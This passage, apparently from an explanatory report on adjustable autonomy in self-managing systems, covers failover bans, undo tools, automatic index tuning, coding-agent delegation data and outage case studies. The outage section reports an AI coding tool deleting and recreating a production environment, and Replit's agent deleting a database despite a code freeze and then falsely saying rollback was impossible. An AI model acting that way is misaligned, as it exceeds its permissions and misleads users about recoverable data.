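Then the administrator records who has control, why, and until when, for example "database upgrade, until 3:30". Without this record, a colleague who noticed at 2:40 that failover was off might take it for a mistake and turn it back on. Or the administrator might finish the upgrade and forget to lift the ban, and nothing would switch to B when A fails on Saturday.

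The upgrade may still be unfinished when the ban expires at 3:30. Returning control automatically could let the manager switch servers in the middle of the work, but extending the ban could leave the database unprotected for days. A reasonable compromise is to page the administrator at 3:15, then a colleague, and return control at 3:30 only if the servers pass checks. If the checks fail and nobody answers, the choice between a risky switch and an unprotected database depends on how much harm delay and error would do, as it did for Scerri and colleagues.

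Before returning control, the administrator checks that B has caught up and that the two servers' software versions still work together. White and colleagues' interfaces for reading a manager's current policies and telling it to test itself would help here. A hypothetical question of the kind Chess and colleagues propose would help more, because the administrator could ask what the manager would do if it had control now. If the manager had counted the three restarts as three failures, it might answer that it would switch to B at once. The administrator could then clear the manager's record before lifting the ban and restoring its obligation, rather than discovering the problem only when the manager switched.

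### Undoing what the manager did

Withdrawing permission doesn't repair damage a manager has already done. Restoring a backup might, but it also discards everything customers and staff have done since the backup was made. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a tool for email servers designed to keep this later work.

Suppose someone misconfigures a spam filter at noon, and the server throws away good mail until an administrator notices at four. The tool first rewinds everything on the server's disks to a point before noon. The administrator then repairs the filter or makes any other change. Finally, the tool replays the afternoon by delivering the mail again and repeating what users did with their messages, and this time the good mail gets through.

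Replay works because the tool sits between users and the server and records what each person asked for, regardless of what the server then did. If a user deletes a message, the tool stores the delete request and a permanent name for the message. Thirteen types of request covered the most common email functions. The storage system kept up to 31 disk snapshots, including as many as 20 from the past day, and these could go back a month.

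In *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, Brown and Patterson allow any change during the repair step because the most confusing problems are often ones that nobody has seen before. They also argue that automated systems can almost always reach exceptional states that need a person. The tool can also undo the effects of a software bug or a bad upgrade, so it would work for an autonomic manager's mistakes as well as an administrator's.

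The tool's main limit is that a replay cannot change what people outside the system have already seen. After a replay, a message that someone has read may have changed or disappeared. The tool usually puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. If the user had deleted a message because of its content, and that content then changed, the tool would typically cancel the deletion and let the user decide again.

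Rejected mail is harder to deal with. Once a sender has received a final failure notice, the tool won't deliver the message during replay, because the sender may already have acted on the notice, perhaps by calling the recipient. Brown and Patterson therefore delay the final notice, typically by four hours, and tell the sender at once that the server will keep trying. An administrator who fixes the problem within that time can still deliver the mail normally.

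A shop has more of these outside effects. If a manager restores an old stock list and the website sells 40 lamps that the shop doesn't have, a replay with the correct list would reject those orders. But 40 customers already have confirmations, and the shop may have charged their cards. The tool could help identify them, but the shop would still have to refund them and apologize. Brown and Patterson acknowledge in *Rewind, Repair, Replay* that it is hard to separate recoverable changes from unrecoverable ones.

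The design also works best when users reach a service through a narrow, well-defined set of requests, as with email. The prototype rewound the whole service at once, and a service spread over many machines with shared data might need more complicated methods. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) tested the tool with human participants and found benefits for dependability, along with behaviour that needed improvement.

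Rewinding can reverse a transfer of control. If the shop keeps its policies on the same disks as the orders database, returning those disks to their state at midnight also removes the ban that the administrator imposed at 1:50. The failover manager would then regain its permission during the repair. The shop should therefore store its policies where the rewind doesn't affect them.

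## What controls do management products offer, and which settings do people choose?

KAoS, Unity and the email undo tool came from research laboratories. Companies that bought management software in the early 2000s got simpler controls, and many features IBM sold as autonomic only gave advice. Among IBM's competitors, HP promoted a programme called Adaptive Enterprise, Sun had N1, and Microsoft had the Dynamic Systems Initiative.

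### IBM's first products

IBM's WebSphere Application Server, which runs web applications, came with a Performance Advisor. According to Barrett and colleagues, it collected performance data in a test environment, analysed them and suggested actions. Another tool, the Log and Trace Analyzer, matched events from the logs of web servers, application servers and databases, and compared them with a list of known symptoms. Both tools left it to the administrator to decide whether to change anything.

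IBM's DB2 database went a little further. *A DB2 That Manages Itself?* (Lohman, 2004), a set of slides from IBM's Almaden laboratory, describes features that gave advice, features that acted when someone asked, and one that worked in the background.

| DB2 feature | What it did | Who made the change |
|---|---|---|
| Index Advisor (1999) | Suggested indexes for a set of queries | The administrator |
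| Configuration Advisor (2002) | Chose about 36 settings from the answers to seven questions | The software, when someone ran it |
| Health Center (2002) | Sent alerts and suggested remedies | The administrator, or the software on request |
| Automated statistics collection (2004) | Updated the figures DB2 uses to plan queries | The software, in the background |

The Index Advisor matters most here because Microsoft later automated the same task. An index is a sorted list, like the index of a book, that speeds up some searches by letting a database find rows without reading a whole table. However, it takes up disk space, and the database must update it whenever the table changes.

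The Index Advisor used DB2's query optimizer to estimate each query's cost with the existing indexes and with the best hypothetical ones. It credited the difference, as a benefit, to every new index the query would use. It then ranked the indexes by total benefit divided by size and accepted them from the top until they filled the available disk space. Finally, it swapped a few accepted indexes for rejected ones to see if the result improved.

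Suppose the shop has 25 gigabytes to spare. An index of orders by product would take 5 gigabytes and save an estimated 300 seconds of work a day, or 60 seconds per gigabyte. An index by customer would take 20 gigabytes and save 600 seconds, or 30 per gigabyte, and one by date would take 10 gigabytes and save 200 seconds, or 20 per gigabyte. The advisor would recommend the first two, which together fill the available space.

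All these savings are estimates, since nobody has run a query with the new indexes yet. An administrator who followed the advice could time the queries before and after. Software that created indexes by itself would have to do the same to detect a wrong estimate.

IBM may have automated statistics before indexes partly because collecting statistics at a bad moment slows the database only for a while, whereas a bad index keeps taking up space and slowing down new orders until someone removes it. DB2 also limited the slowdown by reducing statistics work when the database was busy. Lohman doesn't give this reason, but he does describe IBM's strategy in his slides. IBM would "earn the DBA's trust" with tools that made the database administrator's job easier, and the administrator would keep the final decision. The longer-term goal was complete automation. He doesn't explain there what would then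 happen to the administrator's final decision.

### The settings in Azure SQL Database

Azure SQL Database is a service that runs customers' databases in Microsoft's data centres. According to Microsoft's documentation, the service can automatically create an index, drop an index, or force a query to use an earlier execution plan (the steps the database takes to answer the query). Customers can switch each of these three actions on or off separately.

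| Automatic action | Default | Available in | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create an index | Off | Azure SQL Database | Skips tables over 10 GB and indexes that would fill more than 90 percent of the database's maximum size |
| Drop an index | Off | Azure SQL Database | Removes only duplicates and indexes unused for 90 days, and never removes unique indexes |
| Return to the last good plan | On | Azure SQL Database and Azure SQL Managed Instance | Applies only when a query's new plan is slower than its previous good one |

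The default settings are sensible because going back to an old plan takes no disk space and restores something that has already worked on this database, while a new index uses space and its benefit is only estimated. But the defaults are different in Microsoft's data analysis platform, Fabric, where SQL databases create indexes automatically from the start.

A customer can choose the settings for a whole server or for a single database. Microsoft's *Monitor queries and improve workload performance with automatic tuning* recommends choosing them at the server level and making exceptions for databases that need them. Suppose the shop has 20 databases on one server. The administrator could allow automatic indexing on the server but forbid it on the orders database, and later changes to the server's settings would not lift the ban. The other 19 databases, and any added later, would follow the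 server's settings unless someone gave them their own.

Changing these settings in the Azure portal requires at least the SQL Database contributor role, which also lets a person apply recommendations. Someone with only the Reader role can view recommendations but not apply them. Azure therefore separates the authority to grant control from the ability to monitor the system, as KAoS did with its policies about policies.

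The service can also suspend its own tuning to protect a database's performance. Tuning stops too if the Query Store, which records how the database's queries perform, is switched off or runs out of space. The portal then shows that the system has disabled the option, but an administrator who turned it on months ago might still assume that it works. One administrator told Barrett and colleagues that he preferred typed commands to graphical tools because the graphical tools often showed out-of-date information. With Azure's tuning, he would want to check the actual state as well as the setting he had chosen.

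The basic choices are on, off and inherit. An administrator who wants automatic indexing only until Monday has to switch it off on Monday or write a script to do it. People forget tasks like this, just as they forget to lift the ban on failover after a database upgrade.

### One index, from recommendation to reversal

Suppose the shop keeps its product reviews in Azure SQL Database. The reviews table takes up 6 gigabytes, and the database uses 40 of its 50-gigabyte maximum. Customers often look up all the reviews by one person, which makes the database read the entire table.

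The service must first monitor the database. According to Microsoft's *Find and apply performance recommendations*, some recommendations need at least a day of observation, and steady patterns are easier to optimize than occasional bursts. The service then determines that an index of reviews by author would help. The index would take 3 gigabytes and bring the database to 86 percent of its maximum size, so the service can recommend it. If the index took 6 gigabytes, it would bring the database to 92 percent, and the administrator would not see the recommendation.

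The recommendation appears in a list, marked as high, medium or low impact, with the command that would create the index. The administrator can click "Apply" (approval mode), copy the command and run it by hand, or let the service apply all such recommendations automatically.

The administrator can also discard a recommendation. The service will then never apply it automatically, even with automatic indexing switched on, unless someone restores it to the list. This lets an administrator who knows, for example, that the shop will delete the reviews table next month take back one decision and leave the rest to the software.

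Once someone has approved the index, its status is "Pending" while the service waits for a quiet period, and the administrator can still cancel it. At three in the morning the status changes to "Executing". From then on, nobody can cancel the work, and the service won't pause it even if the database suddenly gets busy. If the shop's marketing department has scheduled an email to every customer for ten past three, the index work and the customers' requests will compete for the same machine.

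After building the index, the service measures whether the queries have become faster. This validation takes between 30 minutes and 72 hours, depending on how often the queries run. If the service detects a slowdown, it removes the index immediately. It also removes the index if it finds no significant improvement. If the index passes, its status becomes "Success", and the administrator can still reverse the change by hand. The history of changes stays available for 21 days, or longer if the customer sends it to another store.

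The service validates the index whether it acted alone or waited for the administrator to click "Apply". But if the administrator runs the command by hand, the service doesn't measure the effect or reverse the change, so the most cautious administrators may get the least protection. Clicking "Apply" lets them keep the decision and leave the checking to the service.

Microsoft later made its database advisor faster at reversing harmful changes. According to its announcement, noticing a slowdown and reversing the change took about 12 hours before the release and at most one hour after it. If a bad index slowed a query that ran 200 times an hour, it would have delayed about 2,400 customers under the old system and at most 200 under the new one. Removing the index doesn't make up for those delays, but it is easier to undo than most repairs because an index contains only data already in the table,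 so none is lost.

The checks can also miss work that runs infrequently. Suppose the shop's accountant runs a large report once a month. The validation lasts three days at most, so it will probably finish before the report runs again. The rule for dropping indexes covers a longer period, but an index that only the annual tax report uses will still look unused for most of the year. If the service drops it in June, the accountant won't notice until the report runs in January. Fink and Frincke's bandwidth policy had the same weakness. On its more expensive service tiers, Microsoft drops only duplicate indexes, not unused ones.

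### How often does automatic indexing fail?

*Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier report that Azure's automatic indexing service had to reverse around 11 percent of the indexes it created because they made queries much slower. That figure may have changed since the report. Wu and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, still call such slowdowns a serious problem for companies that offer automatic indexing.

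Adding an index can slow down a search. Wu and colleagues trace most of the serious cases to the nested-loop join, which combines two tables by taking each row from the first and looking up its matches in the second. A new index makes each lookup faster, so the optimizer is more likely to choose this method. If it underestimates the number of rows, the database has to do more lookups than expected, and the search can become much slower.

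For example, the shop might want all reviews by customers who bought something last month. The optimizer estimates that there are 100 such customers, so at a thousandth of a second per lookup, the query should take a tenth of a second. There are actually 100,000, so it takes 100 seconds. Without the index, the database would have read the whole reviews table once and finished in perhaps five seconds.

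Wu and colleagues also ran 724 queries from 14 benchmark and real workloads, before and after tuning each query. Total running time fell by 47 percent, but 46 queries (about 6 percent) became significantly slower. The 6 percent counts queries, so it can't be compared directly with the 11 percent, which counts indexes. Results varied widely between workloads, which makes the average a poor guide to how tuning will affect a particular database. In three of the 14 workloads, the queries took longer in total after tuning. In another test, which added one index at a time, the queries of one real workload took 53 percent longer in total after the changes.

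An approval step probably wouldn't catch many of these failures, because the optimizer predicts a benefit for good and bad indexes alike, and an administrator reviewing its recommendations sees the same optimistic estimates. Administrators can add what they know about the business, such as the table that is about to disappear. But finding out that an index causes a slow join requires measurement, which the software does at least as well as a person.

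The alternative is to predict the slowdown before creating the index. Wu and colleagues built a detector that looks for expensive nested-loop joins in the plan the optimizer would choose, and corrects the optimizer's estimates with the true row counts from the existing plan. They report that it did significantly better than detectors based on machine learning, which often fail on databases they weren't trained on. They also suggest that, instead of removing the index, one could add a hint telling the optimizer not to use it for the query that slows down. In Azure, the service may stop dropping indexes automatically when queries contain such hints.

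Meta has built an index manager for its own databases. Yadav, Valluri and Zaït (2026) write in *AIM* that the company validated it on thousands of databases behind production systems. They claim it guarantees "no regression" for production workloads and relies less on the query optimizer, whose errors cause much of the trouble at Microsoft. If the guarantee holds, it removes one of the main reasons to ask a person before changing an index. But the claim comes from Meta's engineers about their own software, and other companies' databases may be less uniform.

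### Do customers let the service act?

*Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) describes the service after more than two years of general availability. The service recommended indexes for every database and implemented them automatically for "a large fraction". The paper, written by Microsoft staff, reports that the service significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases.

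Automatic indexing had gone well beyond the trial stage by 2019. It is harder to say how many customers had chosen to trust it, because the fraction is of databases, not customers. Suppose one company turns it on for a server with 500 databases, and ten small companies with one database each leave it off. The service would then act alone on 98 percent of the databases, although only one customer in eleven had chosen this.

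Defaults also make it hard to tell which settings people chose. Under Azure's current defaults, a database creates its own indexes only if somebody switched the option on, for that database or for its server. In Fabric, a database may create them simply because nobody switched the option off. The defaults in 2019 may have differed from today's, so even an exact adoption rate from that year would be hard to interpret.

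An adoption rate also can't be used to test IBM's prediction that administrators would delegate more as they gained experience. That would require following the same administrators over time and recording, in particular, what they did after the service made a mistake. An administrator who saw three indexes reversed in a week might conclude that the service was unreliable, or that its safety check worked well.

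### What users of coding agents do

The best data on experience come from coding rather than systems management. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which uses a language model to write and run programs. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could change the settings to let it run without any approvals. They could also interrupt it at any time.

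People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20 percent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. It rose gradually, roughly as IBM had predicted for administrators.

However, experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users still supervised the agent, but in a different way. The Decoder, a news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are consistent with the figures, since the rate almost doubled but experienced users still let about 91 percent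 of turns run without interruption.

The rise in delegation might also have causes other than growing trust. Manual approval was the default, so some beginners may not have found the other setting yet. People who disliked working with the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. The product was also improving. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, which gave those employees good reason to intervene less, whatever their experience. Their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 over the same period.

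Anthropic also looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It had Claude rate each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy (how independently the agent seemed to work). Two groups of actions resemble an administrator's job. Automated system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while installing fixes on live web applications scored 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. So companies seemed to give agents more freedom to watch systems than to change them. The scores are a model's judgement of single actions out of context, so they support only a rough comparison.

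People were involved in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Both numbers are probably too high, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving every step of a task with hundreds of steps isn't practical, so people may give up step-by-step approval on the work that is hardest to judge.

The agent can make up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It asked the user to choose between approaches in 35 percent of its stops, and asked for approval or confirmation in 11 percent. With these stops, the software itself transfers a little control to the user, as Friday did in Electric Elves. The study doesn't show that Claude stopped at the right moments, and Anthropic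 says some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder points out that Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI promote a similar idea, and all three companies sell AI.

Delegation is easier in coding than in running a data centre, because a programmer can test new code and compare it with the old version before any customer uses it. An administrator's repair often takes effect on a live system. Anthropic also notes that people may delegate more slowly when checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Index tuning is closer to coding than most administration is, because the service can measure a change's effect and undo the change. The coding results therefore probably apply more to index tuning than to tasks such as deleting order logs.

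Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans, including those for individuals and teams, according to its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This mode lets the agent work for longer without manual review. The company argues that manual review can become a habit, since users approve 97 percent of permission requests. It also claims that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who use it deliver about 25 percent more code changes. Those customers chose to adopt auto mode, so they may have been more productive anyway.

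The 97 percent approval rate may mean that users click without reading, or that nearly all the requests are harmless. Either way, users answer about 33 requests for each one they refuse. That is worth their time if the agent is asking to delete a customer database, but not if it is asking to list the files in a folder, so a single default for both kinds of action will be wrong for one of them. The new default also makes future figures harder to interpret, because users who never open the settings used to count as cautious and will now count as delegating.

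## What do outages show about handing over control and taking it back?

Companies often publish a report after a serious outage, and the best reports give the minute when the software acted and the minute when people stopped it. They describe four ways to lose control of a self-managing system: the company gives the software too much freedom, an administrator switches the software off but it doesn't stay off, people can't reach the controls, or people take over and then make a mistake of their own.

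### Too much freedom: GitHub and Kiro

GitHub, a service that stores programmers' code, keeps other records, such as comments and login details, in groups of database servers. In 2018, one server in each group, the primary, accepted new data, and up to dozens of others copied it. The primaries were on the US East Coast, with copies on the West Coast. If a primary failed, a program called Orchestrator made one of the copies the new primary.

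GitHub had some reason to trust Orchestrator, because the program took each server's configuration and location into account before promoting it, and the company tested the procedure continuously (GitHub, 2016).

GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes how maintenance work cut off the main East Coast data centre for 43 seconds at 22:52 UTC. Orchestrator, GitHub's database failover software, ran at three sites and acted by majority vote. The two sites that could still reach each other formed a majority and moved the primary databases to the West Coast. When the connection came back, GitHub's applications started writing to the new primaries. Orchestrator had followed its configuration, but applications on the East Coast couldn't handle the delay of sending most of their database requests across the country.

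Alerts began at 22:54, and by 23:02 engineers knew that the databases were in the wrong arrangement. At 23:07 they locked the tools that release new software to prevent further changes. They couldn't safely move the primaries back, because each coast now held data that the other lacked. The East Coast had only a few seconds' worth of this data (954 changes in one of the busiest database groups), but the West Coast had more than half an hour's worth. GitHub decided to keep all of it and accept a longer outage.

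The staff rebuilt the East Coast databases from backups, which meant transferring and loading several terabytes, and then let them catch up with the West Coast databases. At 06:51 the staff expected to finish in about two hours, but the databases weren't in sync until 16:24. By then more than five million notifications to other services were waiting, and GitHub didn't clear the backlog until 23:03. The disruption lasted 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the network fault.

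GitHub needed a limit that was in place beforehand. An off switch would have come too late, because the databases had already diverged by the time anyone saw an alert. GitHub planned to bar Orchestrator from moving primaries between regions while still letting it promote copies within a region. A rule that made Orchestrator wait two minutes before any move across the country might also have worked, because the connection was restored within that time. The rule would add two minutes of downtime whenever the East Coast data centre really failed, which seems minor compared with a day-long incident.

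In December 2025, an AI agent made the changes that led to a smaller outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report based on four unnamed sources. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the changes didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally have required.

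Amazon calls this user error. It says a misconfigured role interrupted one service, which shows customers their costs, in one of 39 regions. It also says the same could have happened with any other tool or by hand. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption. A spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

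The two accounts disagree about whether to blame the AI, but they agree on the permissions, which matter most here. A person with the same role could have deleted the same system, as Amazon says, but an engineer can hold unnecessarily broad permissions for years without using them, while an agent that chooses its own method may try anything its permissions allow. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but The Decoder gives no company figures to support this.

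Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Decoder finds such measures hard to reconcile with the claim of user error, but peer review is also a sensible response to human error. The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon first said this incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". Elsewhere it issued a broader denial, calling the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false".

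### Switching off software that doesn't stay off: Reddit and Replit

Reddit, a discussion site, gets about half as much traffic at night as during the day. To save money, it used an autoscaler, a program that adds servers when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. The autoscaler also replaced broken servers. Each server registered itself in a directory called ZooKeeper, and the autoscaler treated any server missing from it as broken.

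In August 2016 Reddit had to move this directory to a new network. Williams, the head of the company's infrastructure team, describes the plan in the talk *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*. The staff would start a new directory, stop the autoscaler, point every server to the new directory, and finally point the autoscaler there and restart it.

They had moved about a third of the servers when those servers shut down. Puppet, a program that keeps machines in a prescribed configuration, ran every half hour and had restarted the autoscaler, which was still reading the old directory. The moved servers were missing from that directory, so the autoscaler terminated them.

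The autoscaler then replaced the servers it had shut down. But some of the lost machines were caches, which keep frequently requested data in memory, and their replacements were empty. Requests that the caches would have answered went to the databases and overwhelmed them. The Register (2016) reports that the site was down for over an hour and didn't run normally until three hours after the outage began. O'Reilly's *Governor*, a section of a book on software design, reports that the autoscaler shut down nearly every server. Williams's figure is more plausible, since it matches the share the team had moved.

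Puppet and the autoscaler both worked as designed. The staff had withdrawn control from the autoscaler but had not changed Puppet's instructions, which still required the autoscaler to be running.

Williams suggests putting an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script, so that it would have exited immediately if Puppet restarted it. A simpler precaution would have been to stop the autoscaler and wait half an hour before moving the first server. The autoscaler would have restarted while every server was still in the old directory, and the staff could have found the problem without losing anything.

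Reddit also planned to limit how many servers the next autoscaler could affect at once. Such a limit works even when nobody knows the software is running. Educative's *Automation Goes Really Fast* quotes an AWS report on a tool that removed too much capacity too quickly. AWS slowed the tool down and stopped it from taking any subsystem below its minimum capacity.

An administrator may try to withdraw control from an AI agent simply by telling it to stop. Replit is a service whose AI agent writes and runs software for its users. In July 2025, the agent deleted the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin, even though he had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no changes. The agent evidently still had access to the database, so the freeze worked only if the agent complied.

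The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, according to Fortune (2025). This was wrong, and Lemkin got the data back. In a post quoted by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent had said it destroyed every version of the database. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data that still existed. He needed a way to check the backups that didn't depend on the software that had just failed. He learned little from the agent's explanation, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

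Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production databases, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change live code.

### Unable to reach the controls: Facebook

On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command took Facebook and its other services, including Instagram and WhatsApp, off the internet. The command was meant to assess the capacity of the company's backbone, the network that connects its data centres, but it disconnected all of them.

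Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) explains that the company had an automatic audit tool to stop commands like the one that caused the outage, but a bug kept the tool from stopping it. More reliable automation would have prevented the outage, because a person wrote or chose a bad command and a working check would have blocked it. An expert quoted by Communications of the ACM found it alarming that so much could depend on one audit tool.

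Other automation then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites had DNS servers, which translate a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address of a machine. If these servers couldn't reach the data centres, they stopped advertising their own location to the rest of the internet. This is a good rule when one site has a bad connection, since users can go to another site. But this time every site lost contact with the data centres and stopped advertising its location, so nobody could find the DNS servers even though they still worked.

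Each site applied the rule independently of the others. A limit on how many sites could withdraw at once would have kept the DNS servers reachable. Users still couldn't have loaded Facebook, because the data centres were disconnected, but some of the tools engineers needed might have kept working.

The engineers normally investigated outages with internal tools, many of which broke without DNS. They also couldn't reach the data centres over the usual network or the separate emergency network. Facebook therefore sent people to the buildings, where strict security slowed them down. Even with physical access, they couldn't easily modify the equipment, because Facebook had designed it to resist intruders. Data Center Dynamics reports that employees were also locked out of their offices.

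Once the backbone was running, the engineers couldn't switch everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden surge could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The staff had learned to bring back the load gradually through "storm" drills, in which the company deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, although they had never rehearsed the loss of the whole backbone.

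ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks, puts Facebook's outage at almost six hours, and Data Center Dynamics puts it at seven. Facebook still considers its tight security worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is reasonable for door locks, but an emergency network that fails together with the main one is harder to defend. A company would have the same problem if it could suspend its autonomic manager only through a web page hosted on servers the manager controls.

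### Taking over and making a mistake: GitLab

GitLab, another service for storing code, had two database servers in January 2017. The primary handled all the work, and the secondary held a copy in case the primary failed. On 31 January a problem with spam accounts overloaded the databases, and the automatic copying fell so far behind that, according to Increment, it could no longer continue. An engineer had to restart it by hand.

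According to GitLab's timeline, quoted by InfoQ (2017), the engineer suspected that an empty data directory on the secondary was preventing the copying program from running, and decided to remove the directory. At around 11 p.m. UTC, he ran the command on the primary instead. The primary's name began with "db1" and the secondary's with "db2". He noticed after a second or two, but when he stopped the deletion, only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained, as GitLab reported at the time.

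GitLab permanently lost the changes made to its database between 17:20 and midnight. *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) estimates that the loss affected about 5,000 projects and 5,000 comments. GitLab could have lost more, because it normally took a disk snapshot only every 24 hours, but an engineer had happened to take an extra one for unrelated work about six hours before the outage.

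This case shows that an administrator who takes over from automation faces a system in an unusual state, without its normal safety margin (here the second copy), and possibly late at night. It doesn't show that the automation should have kept control, because the automation had already stopped working.

Software could have stopped the engineer, without any information about replication, by blocking commands to delete the data directory of whichever server was handling customers' requests. It would have checked the command's effect and left the choice of repair to him, as Bainbridge recommends. The outages at GitLab and Facebook therefore support adding automation that can block actions but can't start them.

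### Taking one decision back: AWS in October 2025

DynamoDB, an AWS database service, automatically keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how this automation deleted a record it was supposed to maintain.

A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan, which lists the machines that should receive requests. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that the system keeps working if one copy fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. After it finishes, it deletes plans much older than its own.

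Suppose one Enactor starts to apply plan 100 and gets delayed. Meanwhile the Planner produces dozens more plans, and another Enactor quickly applies plan 140. The slow Enactor then reaches DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia and overwrites plan 140 with plan 100, because it made its check long ago. The fast Enactor now cleans up and deletes plan 100 for being old, although that plan is in use. The address record is left empty, and the resulting inconsistency stops all three Enactors from applying any further plan. (The plan numbers are invented, but AWS describes this sequence.)

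This happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Customers and other AWS services could immediately no longer make new connections to DynamoDB. By 12:38 a.m. engineers had traced the failure to the DNS records. By 1:15 their temporary fixes had brought back important internal tools, and by 2:25 they had restored all the records. Having three Enactors didn't help, because the fault left all of them stuck in the same way.

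Restoring the records started a second set of problems. The program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them during the outage. When it tried to reconnect to all of them at once, its attempts expired faster than it could complete them. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14, after trying several other fixes, engineers reduced the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, and by 5:28 the program had reconnected to every server.

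New virtual servers could now start, but AWS's network software was slow to connect them. Automatic health checks tested some of them before they were connected and found them unreachable. The checks removed these working machines from service, then returned them when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system and triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back and resolved the connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m., shortly after new servers were working normally.

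Of the interventions in these outages, this one comes closest to what advocates of adjustable autonomy have in mind. The engineers took back a single decision, whether to remove machines that failed a health check. They left the rest of the automation running and returned the decision to it four and a half hours later, when the conditions that had made the checks unreliable were gone. AWS doesn't explain why the engineers took 2 hours and 44 minutes after detection to intervene.

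Automation in another service, the data warehouse Redshift, kept attempting a repair that couldn't work. As login credentials on its machines expired, the software tried to replace the machines, but no new ones could start. The replacement process left customers' databases unavailable while they waited. Engineers stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 a.m. but didn't restore the last of these databases until 4:05 the next morning. The software could have avoided starting these repairs by first checking that a replacement machine was available.

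After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the fault, even though it calls such automation crucial. Its report doesn't describe how the company would update the records in the meantime. AWS also decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, which is similar to Reddit's remedy.

### Where the time went

| Outage | Staff knew what was wrong after | Main repair complete after | Service back to normal after |
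|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 2016 | "a moment" | more than 1 hour | 3 hours |
| GitHub, 2018 | 10 minutes | 12 hours 20 minutes | 24 hours 11 minutes |
| AWS, 2025 | 50 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |

The main repair means bringing the site back for Reddit, moving the primary databases back to the East Coast for GitHub, and restoring the DNS records for AWS. The last AWS figure excludes the Redshift databases that took longer to recover.

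Diagnosis took up a small part of each outage. Administrators who lose situation awareness should take longer over it, and a 50-minute diagnosis matters for a service as widely used as DynamoDB. But most of the delay came from the state the automation left the systems in, with diverged data at GitHub, empty caches at Reddit and a huge backlog at AWS. A better display would not have shortened that part of the delay. The outages are therefore a stronger argument for limiting in advance what software can do in its first minute, before anyone has time to look, than for improving displays.

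### What the reports leave out

We can't tell from these outages how often self-managing systems fail. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) used a larger sample from the VOID, a public collection of more than 10,000 incident reports. A search for terms such as "automation", "load balancer" and "self-healing" returned 459 reports, and the final analysis included 189 of them. People had to intervene in 75 percent of the incidents analyzed.

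That figure covers only publicly reported outages, so it doesn't measure how often automation needs human help overall. When software replaces a broken server and no customer notices, nobody writes a public report. Suppose a failover program handles 1,000 faults in a year, 990 of them without trouble. The other ten become outages, and the company publishes reports on four, in three of which people had to step in. People therefore intervened in 75 percent of the reported outages, but in at most 1 percent of all the faults.

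Near misses are also rare in public reports. According to InfoQ, the VOID's researchers suggest this is because near misses are harder to detect, don't trigger a company's formal incident process, and can hurt its image if publicized. The published cases therefore leave out many successes by both people and software, so we can't use them to determine which should have more control.

The companies also write most of these reports and choose how to describe the cause, as the dispute over Kiro shows. A fair comparison would need a log of every fault, including those the software fixed while the administrator was asleep.

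## How well do systems manage themselves when nobody steps in?

Researchers who deliberately cause faults in a system know about each one, so they can count the successful repairs that public outage reports leave out. Their results bear on the most serious objection to adjustable autonomy, that a competent enough system wouldn't need it. If the shop's manager repaired every fault correctly, waiting for an administrator would only lose sales, and an administrator who took over might make things worse.

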